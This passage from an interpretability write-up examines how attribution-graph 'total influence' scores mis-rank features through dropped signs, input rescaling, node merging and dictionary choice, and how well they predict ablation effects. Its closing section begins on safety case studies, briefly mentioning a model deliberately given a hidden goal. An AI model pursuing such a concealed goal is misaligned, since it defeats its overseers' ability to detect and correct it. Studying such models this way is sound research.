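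Ameisen and colleagues' tests of total influence can't reveal such errors of direction. The researchers compared the score with the size of each ablation's effect and ignored the effect's sign, because the score has no sign.

### When nodes are merged before signs are dropped

Researchers often merge nodes to make a graph easier to read. They may combine copies of a feature at different token positions, or group similar features into what Ameisen and colleagues call a supernode. If they add up the signed effects before taking absolute values, opposite effects cancel and don't count toward the score.

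In the P-Q-R-M example, suppose a researcher merges Q and R. Whether M ranks above or below P and the merged node then depends on whether the researcher first adds the signed effects or takes their absolute values. Adding first gives the merged node an edge of 5 − 5 = 0 to the logit. M then supplies all of the logit's remaining input, so M and e2 score 1, while P, e1 and the merged node score 0. Taking absolute values first gives the merged node a score of 0.833, equal to P's, and leaves M at 0.167.

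Ameisen and colleagues reduce this problem by generally grouping features whose effects on later nodes have the same sign. This rule would keep Q and R separate. It is harder to follow when a program merges positions automatically, because the same feature can support a target from one token and oppose it from another.

*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad et al., 2025) measured how the order of summing and taking absolute values affects the ranking of edges between components in GPT-2 small, again on indirect object identification. In one ranking, the absolute values of an edge's scores were summed across positions. In the other, the signed scores were summed across positions first, and the absolute value of the sum was then taken for each example. Of the top 1% of edges, 17.1% differed between the two rankings, compared with only 3.9% when the same method was repeated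 on different subsets of the data. For the top 10% of edges, the figures were 12.1% and 2.3%.

Haklay and colleagues give an invented example in which the edge with the highest score at any position, 100, ranks last when scores are summed, because its scores at other positions cancel it. Summing absolute values has a different weakness, since an edge with small effects at many positions can rank above one with a large effect at a single position. When they compared ranking edges by this sum with ranking them by their largest absolute value, 17.5% of the edges in the top 1% differed.

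*DifFRACT* applies total influence to a diffusion model with 1,024 image positions, which is a strong reason to merge positions. It first builds the graph with separate nodes for each position, then sums each feature's signed effects across positions, and only then takes absolute values and prunes. Merging before building the graph would be worse, because a source whose effects cancel across positions would never enter the graph. In the targets *DifFRACT* examined, cancellation did not appear to be the main limitation.

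*DifFRACT* mostly merges error and input nodes, not features. It combines all the reconstruction errors in one layer of the image stream into a single node, so positive errors at some positions can cancel negative ones at others. This may make the errors' share of the influence look smaller than it would with separate nodes.

Even an unmerged graph contains some cancellation of this kind. Each edge is a signed sum over the routes through the residual stream and the attention heads, and with a cross-layer transcoder it also covers every layer the source feature writes to. Suppose two attention heads replaced Q and R in the example, with the same effects. Because heads are not nodes, P would have one direct edge to the logit, with a value of 5 − 5 = 0, and its total influence would be zero instead of 0.833. The score discards signs only after the routes within each edge have been summed, so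 it depends partly on which parts of the model the researcher chose to represent as nodes.

Splitting paths into even and odd can make merging safer. If no member of a group feeds another, a program can add up the members' even paths and odd paths separately. Merging Q and R then gives a node with 0.417 of each, which shows both that the node affects the logit and that its effects cancel.

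## How rescaling each node's inputs distorts the ranking

Discarding signs introduces error into the ranking, and so does the division that turns direct effects into shares. This division lowers the strength of any path through a feature whose inputs largely cancel, however much the path contributes to the output.

### What the strength of a path measures

Let G(t) be the gross input of a node t, the sum of the absolute values of its inputs. The node's cancellation ratio (not a standard term) compares the net input with the gross:

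c(t) = |Σ direct effect of s on t| / G(t)

A ratio of 1 means that none of the inputs cancel, and a ratio near 0 means that they cancel almost completely. A feature with inputs of 1.0, −0.8 and 0.3 has a ratio of 0.5 / 2.1 = 0.24.

Suppose there are no bias terms and the activation of every active feature equals the sum of its inputs. Then a(t) = c(t) × G(t). Let D(t, s) be the direct effect of s on t, as before. Along the path from s through t to the logit l, the signed linear effect is

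effect = D(t, s) × D(l, t) / a(t)

The matrix A gives the same path a strength of

strength = |D(t, s)| / G(t) × |D(l, t)| / G(l)

Replacing G(t) with a(t) / c(t) shows how the two are related:

strength = |effect| × c(t) / G(l)

Every further feature on the path adds its own ratio. For a path through k features,

strength = |effect| × c(t₁) × c(t₂) × … × c(tₖ) / G(l)

The divisor G(l) is the same for all paths to a given logit, so it doesn't change their order. A direct edge passes through no other feature, so A ranks direct edges correctly by size. Longer paths lose strength at every feature where inputs cancel. If each ratio is 0.5, a path through one feature keeps half its strength and a path through three keeps an eighth.

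Two sources that act only through the same feature also keep their correct order, because the same ratios apply to both. Rescaling distorts comparisons between sources that act through different features.

Each feature in the P-Q-R-M example has a single input, so all the ratios are 1 and P's misleading score comes entirely from the missing signs. Real ratios can be far lower. Oskin found that opposing contributions to a GPT-2 logit are typically 20 times the net, which implies a ratio of 1/41, or 0.024. That figure is for a logit, whose own ratio doesn't affect the ranking, and it covers neurons and attention channels, so ratios for transcoder features may be quite different.

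### Two large inputs that nearly cancel

A second invented graph shows the effect of rescaling alone. Feature T receives +100 from X and −99 from Y, so its activation is 1. Feature K receives +1 from Z, so its activation is also 1. T and K each contribute +1 to the logit, which is therefore 2.

T has a gross input of 199 and a cancellation ratio of 1/199. The path from X through T has a linear effect of 100, and its strength is 100 × (1/199) / 2 = 0.251. The path from Z through K has a linear effect of only 1, but K's cancellation ratio is 1, so the path's strength is 0.5.

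| Removed node | Total influence | Change in the logit if T stays linear | Change if T can't go below zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.251 | −100 | −1 |
| Y | 0.249 | +99 | +99 |
| Z | 0.5 | −1 | −1 |

Y has the lowest score but, with a realistic activation function, by far the largest effect. Pruning makes this worse. If we ignore everything upstream of X, Y and Z, the scores of the five nodes below the logit sum to 2. At a threshold of 80%, the version of the rule that selects the smallest sufficient set keeps T, K, Z and X and drops Y. A reader would then see X supporting T with an input of 100, but nothing to explain why T's activation is only 1.

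Reducing a node's score is not always a mistake, and X is an example. If T is a ReLU feature, removing X pushes T's input to −99 and its output to zero. T's output was only 1, so the logit falls by 1, the same as for Z. The linear prediction for X is 100 times too large, while its rescaled score is half what it should be relative to Z's. Removing an inhibitory input, however, can raise a feature's activation by much more than its current value. Rescaling is therefore least reliable for inhibitory inputs to features that are only weakly active.

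If Y contributed −101 instead of −99, T's input would be −1 and T would be inactive. T would then have no node in the graph, so Y would get no credit for suppressing it, even though removing Y would raise the logit by 100. Ameisen and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method. Their graphs show only active features by default, so a researcher who suspects that an inactive feature matters has to add it by hand.

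### Opposed inputs and bias terms

Inputs that cancel each other also lower the scores of a node's other inputs. Suppose K receives two more inputs, +5 from U and −5 from V. Its activation is still 1, and removing Z still lowers the logit by 1. But K's gross input rises from 1 to 11, so Z's share falls from 1 to 1/11 and its score from 0.5 to 0.045. U and V each score 0.227.

If the opposed pair acts directly on the logit instead, it dilutes all the other direct inputs equally and leaves their order intact. The pair still uses part of the pruning budget, so weaker nodes may fall below the cutoff.

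The same dilution can make a graph look less complete than it is. If X, Y and Z are tokens and U and V are error nodes, adding U and V lowers the replacement score from 1 to 0.55, even though the two errors cancel exactly and the features still account for all of K's activation.

Bias terms cause errors in both directions. They have no node, so rescaling assigns their contribution to the inputs that have one. With biases, a feature's activation no longer equals c(t) × G(t), and the factor for each feature on a path becomes a(t) / G(t), which can exceed 1.

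A feature with an input of 0.1 from a single source and a bias of 0.9 has an activation of 1. Rescaling gives the source a share of 1, as if it supplied the whole activation, but removing it lowers the activation by only 10%. A second feature, with inputs of 6 and 4 and a bias of −9, also has an activation of 1. Its inputs get shares of 0.6 and 0.4, but removing either one switches the feature off.

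How much this matters depends on the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues compute their features' activations without an encoder bias, so in their graphs the problem can come only from constants elsewhere in the model. Hanna and colleagues' general formula for the dictionaries (trained sets of features) used in circuit tracing includes both an encoder bias and a decoder bias. Giving each feature's bias its own node, with no inputs, would remove this artifact. Backward walks could then end at a bias as well as at a token or an error.

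### Shares recomputed after pruning

Recomputing the shares before edge pruning inflates the surviving inputs of any node that has lost many weak ones.

Suppose a logit gets half of its input from feature J and half from feature H. J gets 10% of its input from S and 1% from each of 90 weak features. H gets 60% of its input from V and 40% from W. The scores are 0.5 each for J and H, 0.3 for V, 0.2 for W, 0.05 for S and 0.005 for each weak feature. If nothing lies further upstream, the scores sum to 2, and a threshold of 80% keeps J, H, V, W, S and ten of the weak features.

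S now supplies half of J's remaining input, so its score rises fivefold to 0.25. Its score overtakes W's, even though S itself has not changed, because J's input was spread over many small sources, most of which are gone, while H's came from two large ones.

Keeping the original gross input as the divisor fixes this. The missing share then counts as unexplained, and S stays at 0.05. Ameisen and colleagues already do this when they calculate completeness and replacement scores for a pruned graph, by counting the removed nodes as errors. However, their edge-pruning step uses a different convention from the scores used to evaluate its result.

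### The case for rescaling

The obvious alternative is to divide each input by the node's net input and keep the sign. These signed shares also sum to one, and their product along a path is proportional to the path's linear effect. For T, the shares are +100 for X and −99 for Y.

As in basic relevance propagation, such shares are unstable when inputs nearly cancel. If X's contribution were 1% larger, these shares would shrink to 50.5 and −49.5, while the rescaled shares would barely change, from 0.503 and 0.497 to 0.505 and 0.495. The edges are exact for the local replacement model, but researchers use them to draw conclusions about the original model, where effects can differ by more than 1%.

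The instability also grows with depth. If every feature has a cancellation ratio of 0.5, the absolute values of its signed shares sum to 2. The combined size of all paths can then double at every feature, reaching 1,024 times its starting value after ten features. The positive and negative paths cancel to the correct net effect in exact arithmetic, but in practice a small error in one edge can be larger than that effect.

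Signed shares can be unstable because their divisor can be close to zero even when the inputs are large. Rescaled shares avoid this problem because their divisor is small only if every input is small. *DifFRACT* adds a small constant to each divisor, which is enough to prevent division by zero for rescaled shares but would not stabilize signed shares.

Rescaling keeps scores between zero and one but makes them less accurate about large opposing effects. Walker and Ewetz provide the most direct test so far of whether this tradeoff is worthwhile, though their method, CAGE, works on a graph of tokens or sentences instead of features.

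Judged by the plain area under the curve in their deletion test on 100 questions, scaling clearly helped only with edges from deleting sentences. Walker and Ewetz also report MAS, a related measure that takes the magnitude of the scores into account. In this table, "raw" means signed and unscaled, and lower is better:

| Model and edge measure | Direct effects only | Non-negative and scaled | Non-negative only | Raw |
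|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B, deleting sentences | 0.360 | 0.250 | 0.325 | 0.332 |
| Qwen-3 8B, attention and gradients | 0.464 | 0.444 | 0.441 | 0.451 |
| Qwen-3 14B, deleting sentences | 0.253 | 0.179 | 0.205 | 0.254 |
| Qwen-3 14B, attention and gradients | 0.438 | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.433 |

The direct-effects column uses non-negative scores. Using raw scores instead changes its values by at most 0.003, except for deletion in the 14-billion-parameter model, where the raw baseline is 0.271.

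With edges from deletion, scaling again does best in both models. MAS also gives some support for dropping negative effects, which the plain area did not. In the larger model, keeping them raises the score from 0.205 to 0.254. With edges from attention and gradients, the three versions score almost equally. The unscaled version leads by 0.003 in the smaller model, which is far too small a gap to matter when the standard deviation between questions is about 0.16.

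Without scaling, counting indirect paths can be worse than ignoring them. For deletion in the 14-billion-parameter model, the non-negative, unscaled version has an area of 0.183, compared with 0.179 for direct effects alone. One of the paper's examples suggests why. When Walker and Ewetz tried to explain two sentences of a response without scaling, the scores grew so much along the paths that only a third sentence, which they had not asked about, appeared important.

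This shows that some form of scaling is needed, but not that dividing by gross input is the best one. The unscaled versions multiply raw scores along a path, which gives meaningless products. Walker and Ewetz did not test dividing by a node's net input, which would have no clear meaning in their graph because a sentence has no activation equal to the sum of its inputs. The cancellation ratio therefore has no exact counterpart in CAGE, and the test can't show how much that ratio distorts a ranking of features.

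For a graph of features, one precaution that takes little work is to compute every kept feature's cancellation ratio from the signed edges, before the program takes absolute values. Where the ratio is low, a researcher can look directly at the feature's strongest inputs, including those that pruning would drop. In the X-Y-Z example, T's ratio of 0.005 would immediately lead the researcher to Y.

### The choice of target

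The influence calculation starts from the target, so changing the target can reverse the ranking. Suppose the only inputs are feature F, which adds 5 to the logits of both "Austin" and "Dallas", and feature G, which adds 2 to "Austin" and subtracts 1 from "Dallas". F scores 0.71 and G scores 0.29 if the target is the "Austin" logit, but F scores 0 and G scores 1 if the target is the difference between the two logits.

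Both rankings are correct. F does more than G to make "Austin" likely compared with the rest of the vocabulary, but only G explains why the model gives "Austin" a higher probability than "Dallas".

The logit target that Hanna and Ameisen use already compares a token's logit with the average logit. Every token in the vocabulary has equal weight in that average, so a single rival token has almost no effect. The gradient of a token's log-probability instead subtracts an average weighted by each token's probability, so likely rivals have a large effect. If "Austin" has a probability of 0.6 and "Dallas" has 0.4, F's first-order effect on the log-probability of "Austin" is 5 − 5 = 0, and G's is 2 − (0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1) = 1.2. The ranking therefore resembles the one for the difference.

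*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) measured how much gradient-based rankings of prompt tokens change when the output token stays fixed and only the quantity to be explained changes. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.57 between logit and log-probability, 0.62 between logit and probability, and 0.47 between log-probability and probability. The top five tokens overlapped by 43% to 60%.

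The last correlation is surprisingly low. At any one input, the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the log-probability times a constant, so switching between them can't change the ranking. The disagreement must have another source, perhaps a method that averages gradients over several inputs, and that source may also explain part of the disagreement with the logit. In an attribution graph, where all effects are linear around one prompt, targeting the probability or the log-probability would give the same ranking, but targeting the logit could give a different one.

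When a graph has several logits, rescaling also distorts how much each one contributes to a feature's score. Suppose two tokens are equally likely, and their logits have gross inputs of 100 and 10. A feature that adds 5 to each logit gets a share of 0.05 in the first and 0.5 in the second. More than 90% of its score then comes from the second, although it raises both logits equally.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) adapts circuit tracing to targets defined by a concept instead of a token. A linear probe is a direction in the model's activations that researchers fit to measure how strongly a concept is present, and this direction can replace the unembedding vector. The ranking then shows which features make the model represent the concept, and these may differ from the features that make it output a related word.

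### How far the ranking depends on the dictionary

A transcoder can represent one concept with a single feature or with several similar ones. If a feature with a score of 0.4 splits into four equal copies in the same layer, each copy scores 0.1 and ranks below an unsplit feature with a score of 0.2. If the copies are in successive layers instead, each gets full credit for the same influence.

The lower score is correct for a single feature, since removing one of the four copies has a quarter of the effect. It is misleading only if a researcher reads the ranking as a ranking of concepts. In Ameisen and colleagues' example acronym prompt, three features respond to "Digital" in different contexts and spellings, and all three support the same later features. The group "say D_" contains six features, while "say _A" contains one.

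Splitting tends to increase with dictionary size. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, and features became less general as the cross-layer transcoder grew. A concept can therefore rank lower just because researchers trained a larger transcoder.

Grouping the copies restores the concept's score. When Ameisen and colleagues draw edges between groups, they add the shares of all members of the source group and average over the members of the target group. But they form the groups by hand, because no automated method they tried covered all the groupings they needed. Grouping after pruning also can't recover copies that the threshold removed.

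Rescaling also makes a node's score depend on how the dictionary divides other nodes into features. Suppose another dictionary represents U and V, the opposed pair of inputs to K, as a single feature. Their effects then cancel within one edge, K's gross input falls from 11 back to 1, and Z's score rises from 0.045 to 0.5. Z, its effect on the model, and its signed total effect are the same in both cases, so this problem comes from rescaling and not from the graph itself.

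Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how much dictionaries vary. They trained pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma-3 4B that differed only in their random starting values. A feature counted as shared if the other transcoder had one with a closely matching encoder and decoder (cosine similarity above 0.7 for both):

| Features in the dictionary | Shared features | Share of all activations |
|---|---|---|
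| 32,000 | 9,800 | 29.6% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 20.4% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 13.7% |

So most activations came from features that had no close match in the other run. These transcoders kept a fixed number of features active per token. With JumpReLU, the activation function that Ameisen and colleagues use, about a quarter of the features recurred (about 67,000 of 262,000). A feature without a match may still be real, since several features in the other dictionary may represent the same information. But its rank in one graph may have no counterpart in a graph built with the other dictionary.

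Over half of the shared features were close copies of single neurons in most of the configurations with a fixed number of active features. Shabalin and Piotrowski also counted how many of the most influential nodes in attribution graphs were such copies. They kept the top 100, 25 or 10 features per token, ranked by total influence:

| Model and layers | Top 100 | Top 25 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
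| Gemma-3 4B, early third | 25% | 15% | 13% |
| Gemma-3 4B, late third | 60% | 56% | 60% |
| Gemma-3 12B, early third | 19% | 16% | 13% |
| Gemma-3 12B, late third | 62% | 66% | 75% |
| Qwen-3 14B, early third | 29% | 22% | 14% |
| Qwen-3 14B, late third | 59% | 53% | 47% |

In late layers, about half or more of the top-ranked features match a neuron in the model itself, so another transcoder would probably find many of them again. In early layers, most top-ranked features have no matching neuron, and stricter pruning makes these features more dominant. If they are as unstable there as in layer 22, the early part of a graph is where the ranking depends most on the particular transcoder. This is an inference, because the experiment on random starting values did not cover early layers.

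Some results carry over between sets of components. Shabalin and Piotrowski noticed a striking overlap between graphs built from transcoders and those built from neurons. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama-3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Three open-source transcoders contained close copies of these neurons, and removing the copies' contributions cut addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Less closely aligned features wrote to the same part of the residual stream but had no strong effect.

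Ranking neurons directly would remove the dependence on random starting values, but it would not solve the problem of splitting. When Gemma-3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active, and each also responds to unrelated things. A ranking of neurons would divide the credit for "red" among these three. The transcoder combines two to four neurons into features that respond specifically to red, so ranking its features gives the credit to parts that a person can label, though another training run might not reproduce them.

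## Does the score predict the effect of removing a component?

Ameisen and colleagues tested total influence against ablation when they introduced it. On a sample of 20 prompts, they ablated every feature and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In its usual form, it compares the original probabilities P with the probabilities Q after the ablation:

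KL = Σ P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x)), summed over all tokens x

The KL divergence is zero if the ablation changes nothing, and it grows as the two distributions become more different. It is never negative, so it doesn't show whether the ablation raised or lowered a token's probability. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.6 and the only other possible token has 0.4. An ablation that lowers the first token to 0.5 gives a KL divergence of 0.020, and one that raises it to 0.7 gives 0.023.

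The researchers compared three predictors of this divergence: a feature's total influence, its direct edge to the logit, and its activation. They calculated the Pearson correlation between the logarithm of each predictor and the logarithm of the divergence. This correlation is 1 when all points lie on a rising straight line. Without logarithms, a few large effects would dominate the result. Logarithms also turn a squared relationship into a straight line, which is useful here because the KL divergence grows with roughly the square of a small change in the logits.

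Total influence had the highest average correlation, followed by direct edges and then activation. Counting indirect paths therefore improves the prediction, as Walker and Ewetz also found for pieces of text. But the comparison did not include the signed total effect, so it doesn't show that discarding signs and rescaling inputs are good ways to count those paths.

### Effects of one feature on another

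A second experiment, also on 20 prompts, tested whether influence predicts how features affect each other. Ameisen and colleagues ablated each feature in the graph and measured the absolute change in each downstream feature's activation, divided by its original activation. The Spearman correlation between this effect and the ablated feature's influence on the downstream feature averaged 0.72.

Suppose the two rankings are related as two normally distributed variables would be. Then that number means that if we pick two source–target pairs at random, the one with more influence also has the larger effect about 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In scatter plots for three example prompts, relatively few pairs combined high influence with no effect, or low influence with a large effect.

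Some of this agreement follows from the way the ablation works. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, and simply subtracting its contribution at each layer during a run could remove the same effect twice. The MLP in layer 3 may depend on the output of layer 2, so its own output already changes when a researcher edits layer 2. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a procedure they call constrained patching:

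1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs.
2. Choose a range of layers and subtract the feature's contribution from the recorded outputs in that range.
3. Run the model again with the MLP outputs in the range fixed at these edited values. Later MLPs respond freely, but attention patterns stay as they were in the original run.

Within the range, MLP outputs cannot change in response to the ablation. A target feature that reads the residual stream there therefore loses only the source's direct contribution, which is what the edge between them measures. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that such experiments are "nearly forced" to confirm direct effects, and that they are certain to do so when the range ends at the target's layer. In the feature-to-feature experiment, the range covered the source's layer and the next two, a choice they call arbitrary.

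If a graph contains a chain from A to B to C, ablating A will weaken B almost automatically, so the real test is whether C weakens too. The average correlation of 0.72 includes both kinds of pair, so the correlation for knock-on effects alone, such as A's effect on C, could be lower.

Even for the pairs where agreement is nearly automatic, the influence and the measured effect need not be perfectly proportional. If only a direct edge joins s to t, and t stays active, the measured effect is |D(t, s)| / a(t), while the influence is |D(t, s)| / G(t). Without bias terms, the influence equals the measured effect multiplied by t's cancellation ratio. The points therefore scatter when this ratio differs between targets, even though every edge is exact.

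Constrained patching also can't measure a feature's whole effect on the output. The range of layers has to end before the last layers so that later MLPs can respond, but a feature may write to layers beyond the range. The researchers therefore tried several ranges in the test on output probabilities.

### Why predictions get worse with depth

Beyond the patched layers, the prediction depends on whether the local replacement model reacts to a change the same way the original model does. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making the same change in both models at one token and comparing the results at each later layer. They changed upstream features, added feature encoder vectors, or added random directions.

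One layer later, the cosine similarity between the two models' responses was about 0.8, where 1 means that both point in the same direction. The squared error was about 0.4 times the squared size of the true response. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 would give the same relative error (2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4), so these averages are consistent with the replacement model getting the size of the response about right at first but its direction partly wrong.

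Further downstream, the predicted direction gradually becomes less accurate, and the error in size can become enormous, especially with larger dictionaries. Per-layer transcoders gave broadly similar results. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that predictions are reasonably good a few layers downstream but much worse after many layers. This is a serious weakness for total influence, because the reason to sum over paths is to credit early features that affect the output through long chains.

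One cause is that an ablation can switch other features on or off, which a linear graph of the active features can't represent. *One Nonlinearity Left*, a blog post, isolates this effect in an artificial network with eight layers, 96 features per layer and no attention. Its experiment reverses the sign of one feature's activation in the first layer, then compares the graph's linear prediction with the network's actual response:

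| Layers downstream | Cosine similarity, live normalization | Cosine similarity, frozen normalization |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.796 | 0.808 |
| 4 | 0.647 | 0.670 |
| 6 | 0.483 | 0.517 |

Freezing the normalization barely improves the prediction, so most of the error must come from the features. About 20 of the 96 features in each layer crossed their activation threshold. The toy network shows that features switching on or off can produce a steep decline on their own, but it is weak evidence about a trained language model.

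Ameisen and colleagues suspect that normalization causes the errors in the size of their replacement model's response. When a change makes the residual stream larger, the original model divides by a larger number, which weakens every contribution. The replacement model still divides by the old number, so its response can grow too large.

The two explanations are compatible because the experiments measure different errors. In the comparison by Ameisen and colleagues, features in the replacement model could switch on and off, so the error from treating them as linear doesn't appear. The toy network had no separate original model to imitate, so the error from imperfect imitation doesn't appear. A ranking by total influence can have both errors, since the linear graph differs from the replacement model, which differs from the original.

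A third source of error is compensation by other components, such as the self-repair that Ahmad and colleagues traced. Ameisen and colleagues note that features inactive before an ablation could also reduce its effect. Their tests freeze the attention patterns, so they would miss any compensation in which attention heads change where they attend.

Redundancy has a similar result even when the model doesn't react to the removal, because several features may each supply more support than the answer needs. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studied this in GPT-2 on indirect object identification, using a sparse autoencoder, which finds features in a model's activations without modeling an MLP's computation. Ablating a feature that responds to a particular name reduced the logit gap between the right and wrong names by an average of 0.67 when that name was the answer. The gap was 3.71 before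 any ablation. With fifteen such features removed together, the model was still correct on 98% of prompts.

This figure probably overstates the redundancy, because features that respond to other names should matter little on any given prompt. The single ablations are more informative. Each had a measurable, specific effect, but one less than a fifth of the typical gap. A ranking can correctly include such features as contributors even though removing any one of them leaves the answer unchanged.

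To get visible changes, researchers often do more than remove a feature. Ameisen and colleagues frequently set features to negative multiples of their original activations. In their acronym example, reversing the sign of the "say _A" group's activation had only a minor effect on the answer, and they had to multiply the activation by −5 to see a clear effect. They also chose the layer range that suppressed the answer most for each group of features in that example. Such experiments support the direction of an effect shown in a graph, but they provide little evidence of how large the effect of simple removal would be.

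### A replication in image-generation models

*DifFRACT* repeated the feature-to-feature test on its 86 graphs of image and text features in FLUX.1 schnell, an image-generation model. Its experiments ablated features in the original model and let attention and all later layers respond, so the test's design did less to force the scores and measured effects to agree.

In each graph, the researchers took the 30 features with the most influence on other features. They ablated each one at its own position and measured the change in the pre-activation of each of the other 29, which gives 870 ordered pairs. Effects run only toward later layers, so at least half of these pairs should show no effect and no influence. The researchers discarded pairs in which both were practically zero.

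| | Image graphs (51) | Text graphs (35) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean Spearman correlation | 0.676 | 0.545 |
| Range | 0.346 to 0.895 | 0.323 to 0.730 |
| Mean Pearson correlation | 0.769 | 0.744 |
| Range | 0.610 to 0.910 | 0.368 to 0.931 |

The Spearman correlation for image graphs is close to the language model's 0.72, even though the ablation is freer. For text graphs it is clearly lower: by the same conversion as before, of two pairs, the one with more influence has the larger effect about 69% of the time.

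The Pearson correlations, calculated here without logarithms, are higher because they depend mostly on the few pairs with very large values, and for those pairs influence closely tracks actual effect. Among pairs with low or moderate influence, two with similar influence can differ in their actual effects by a factor of ten or more.

A mismatch of units may explain some of this scatter. Influence is a share of the target's input, but the experiment measured the absolute change in the target's pre-activation. Removing 10% of the input to a strongly driven feature changes its pre-activation more than removing 10% of the input to a weakly driven one. Ameisen and colleagues divided the change by the target's original activation, which makes the two quantities easier to compare.

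The correlation for image-stream targets was somewhat lower in two other image-generation models, averaging 0.619 in FLUX.1 dev and 0.584 in SD3.5-medium. Missing features don't seem to be the main reason the correlation isn't higher. *DifFRACT* compared graphs built with 500 and 1,500 backward passes on 30 targets. Tripling the number of passes doubled the size of the pruned graphs but raised the correlation only from 0.658 to 0.691.

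These results show that the relationship isn't limited to language models or to cross-layer transcoders, since *DifFRACT* uses per-layer transcoders. But the 86 graphs come from its case studies, not a random sample, and the test did not measure effects on the final image.

### What a good correlation can hide

Because the experiments so far ignore the sign of each effect, their correlations can't show how well the ranking identifies features that support the answer.

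Correlations over all features also give little weight to the top of the list, which is the only part a person will read. Most features in a graph have tiny effects, so a Spearman correlation mostly measures how well the score orders features that pruning would remove.

Imagine a prompt with 1,000 active features and a score that ranks them perfectly by effect, except for one exchange. The ten features with the largest effects swap places with those ranked 101 to 110. Each of these 20 features is 100 places from its proper position, so the formula for the Spearman correlation gives

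1 − 6 × (20 × 100²) / (1,000 × (1,000² − 1)) = 0.9988

Among 1,000 features, a score can correlate almost perfectly with the effect of removal and still rank the ten most important features outside the top 100. A researcher who kept only the top 100 would lose all ten. Conversely, a score that identifies the top 100 correctly but orders the other 900 at random would have a low correlation but work well for pruning.

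The results from *DifFRACT* are reassuring because the experiment covers only 30 influential features per graph and the strongest pairs fit best. For a language model's output, a more useful test would measure how many of the features with the largest ablation effects remain after pruning, with separate results for early features, whose long paths are the hardest to predict.

### Using only the top-ranked features

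Some experiments avoid the problem by changing only the features at the top of a ranking. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) compare total influence with their own score. They edit the weights of Gemma-2 2B to change a single fact, for example moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, and build attribution graphs before and after the edit. Their score multiplies the change in a feature's influence on the answer by its relative change in activation.

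They then return to the unedited model and patch the top-ranked features, using those that disappeared after the edit to suppress the old answer and those that appeared after it to inject the new one. For comparison, they patch the same number of features chosen by total influence, by activation or at random.

The next table gives the change in the answer's logit, relative to the average logit, for sets containing the top 5% of features across 24 edits. The filtered sets are smaller because they include a feature only if it changed more than nearly all features do on prompts about facts the edit should not affect. The sets chosen by influence ranking always contain the same number of features, drawn from the whole graph.

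| Aim | Ranked by change after the edit | Ranked by total influence |
|---|---|---|
| Inject the new answer | +9.98 | +5.90 |
| Inject, filtered | +8.16 | +4.94 |
| Suppress the old answer | −42.4 | −41.3 |
| Suppress, filtered | −24.8 | −35.3 |

Total influence is at least as good as the specialized score for suppression, which is the closer of the two to ablation, and it doesn't require editing the model. It also did better at suppression when Friedman and Song patched one feature at a time, in a smaller sample of eight edits. In that test, ranking the whole graph by activation did no better than choosing at random. Influence also beat activation in the original validation.

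This is the best evidence here that the top of the ranking contains features that matter for the output, but a fall of more than 40 logits may come from reversing features rather than removing them. Friedman and Song multiplied the original activations by several factors, from 0 to −8, and reported each set at its best factor and layer range. They also calculated influence on a single answer's logit, which is more specific than the usual average over several likely tokens.

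Injecting an answer is a harder test of whether features carry specific information, and total influence does worse on it. Birardi and Paulo found the same when they extended their answer-swapping test from Texas to all pairs of US states, and to books, products and paintings.

They compared their labeled groups with features from the top of the influence ranking, adding features until the total influence matched that of the labeled groups. The labeled groups had an extra advantage, because the researchers tried seven combinations of groups for each pair and counted the best. The influence ranking supplied only one set per pair, although both methods included a search for the best strength. The last column shows the labeled groups without either search, using all groups at a fixed strength:

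| Domain | Top features by influence | Labeled groups, best result | Labeled groups, fixed setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 4.2% | 72.8% | 31.4% |
| Books | 4.4% | 77.8% | 6.7% |
| Products | 1.1% | 50.0% | 23.5% |
| Paintings | 7.1% | 16.1% | 4.4% |

Without the searches, the labeled groups still do much better for states and products. Their advantage almost disappears for books, and they do worse for paintings. The paintings figures are the least reliable, because the first two columns cover only 56 pairs and the last covers 90. Another table in the paper lists the best result for products as 41.7%.

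An earlier version of the Texas test shows how much the choice of combination matters. In that version, Birardi and Paulo used the group labels to choose the best combination for the influence-ranked sets as well. The top 21, 100 and 200 features then redirected the answer for 63%, 69% and 82% of the states, compared with 6%, 12% and 2% without the labels. The top of the influence ranking therefore contained features that could produce "Austin", but also others that interfered, and the ranking alone could not distinguish between them.

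Removing the original answer requires much less precision than producing a specific new one. When Birardi and Paulo used random features, matched in number and layer to the labeled groups, the original answer disappeared in 74% to 88% of cases. In three of the four domains, the random features removed it more often than the labeled groups did. But they produced the intended new answer in at most 4.6% of cases at the fixed setting.

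These interventions change many features at once and amplify some of them twentyfold, so they disrupt the model far more than a single ablation does. They still point to a weakness in using KL divergence as the standard of importance. The divergence rises whenever the output changes, whether the removed feature carried information about the answer or removing it only disturbed the computation.

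## Refusals, false answers and hidden goals: ranking the components behind safety-relevant outputs

Safety researchers want to know which components make a model refuse a dangerous request, invent a fact or pursue a goal its developers did not intend. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues published the best-known case studies that use pruned attribution graphs to find out. Most are of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an October 2024 model that is now several generations old, and one is of a model that researchers had deliberately given a hidden goal.

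Lindsey and colleagues grouped related features by hand and settled on the labels and groups before testing them with interventions in the original model. The tests targeted features that had survived pruning, so they can show that the ranking identifies real mechanisms but can't show how many it misses.

### Refusals

Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, because mixing the two creates a toxic gas. It will write one for either substance alone. Anthropic trained the model to begin refusals with "I apologize", so Lindsey and colleagues traced the graph back from the token "I".

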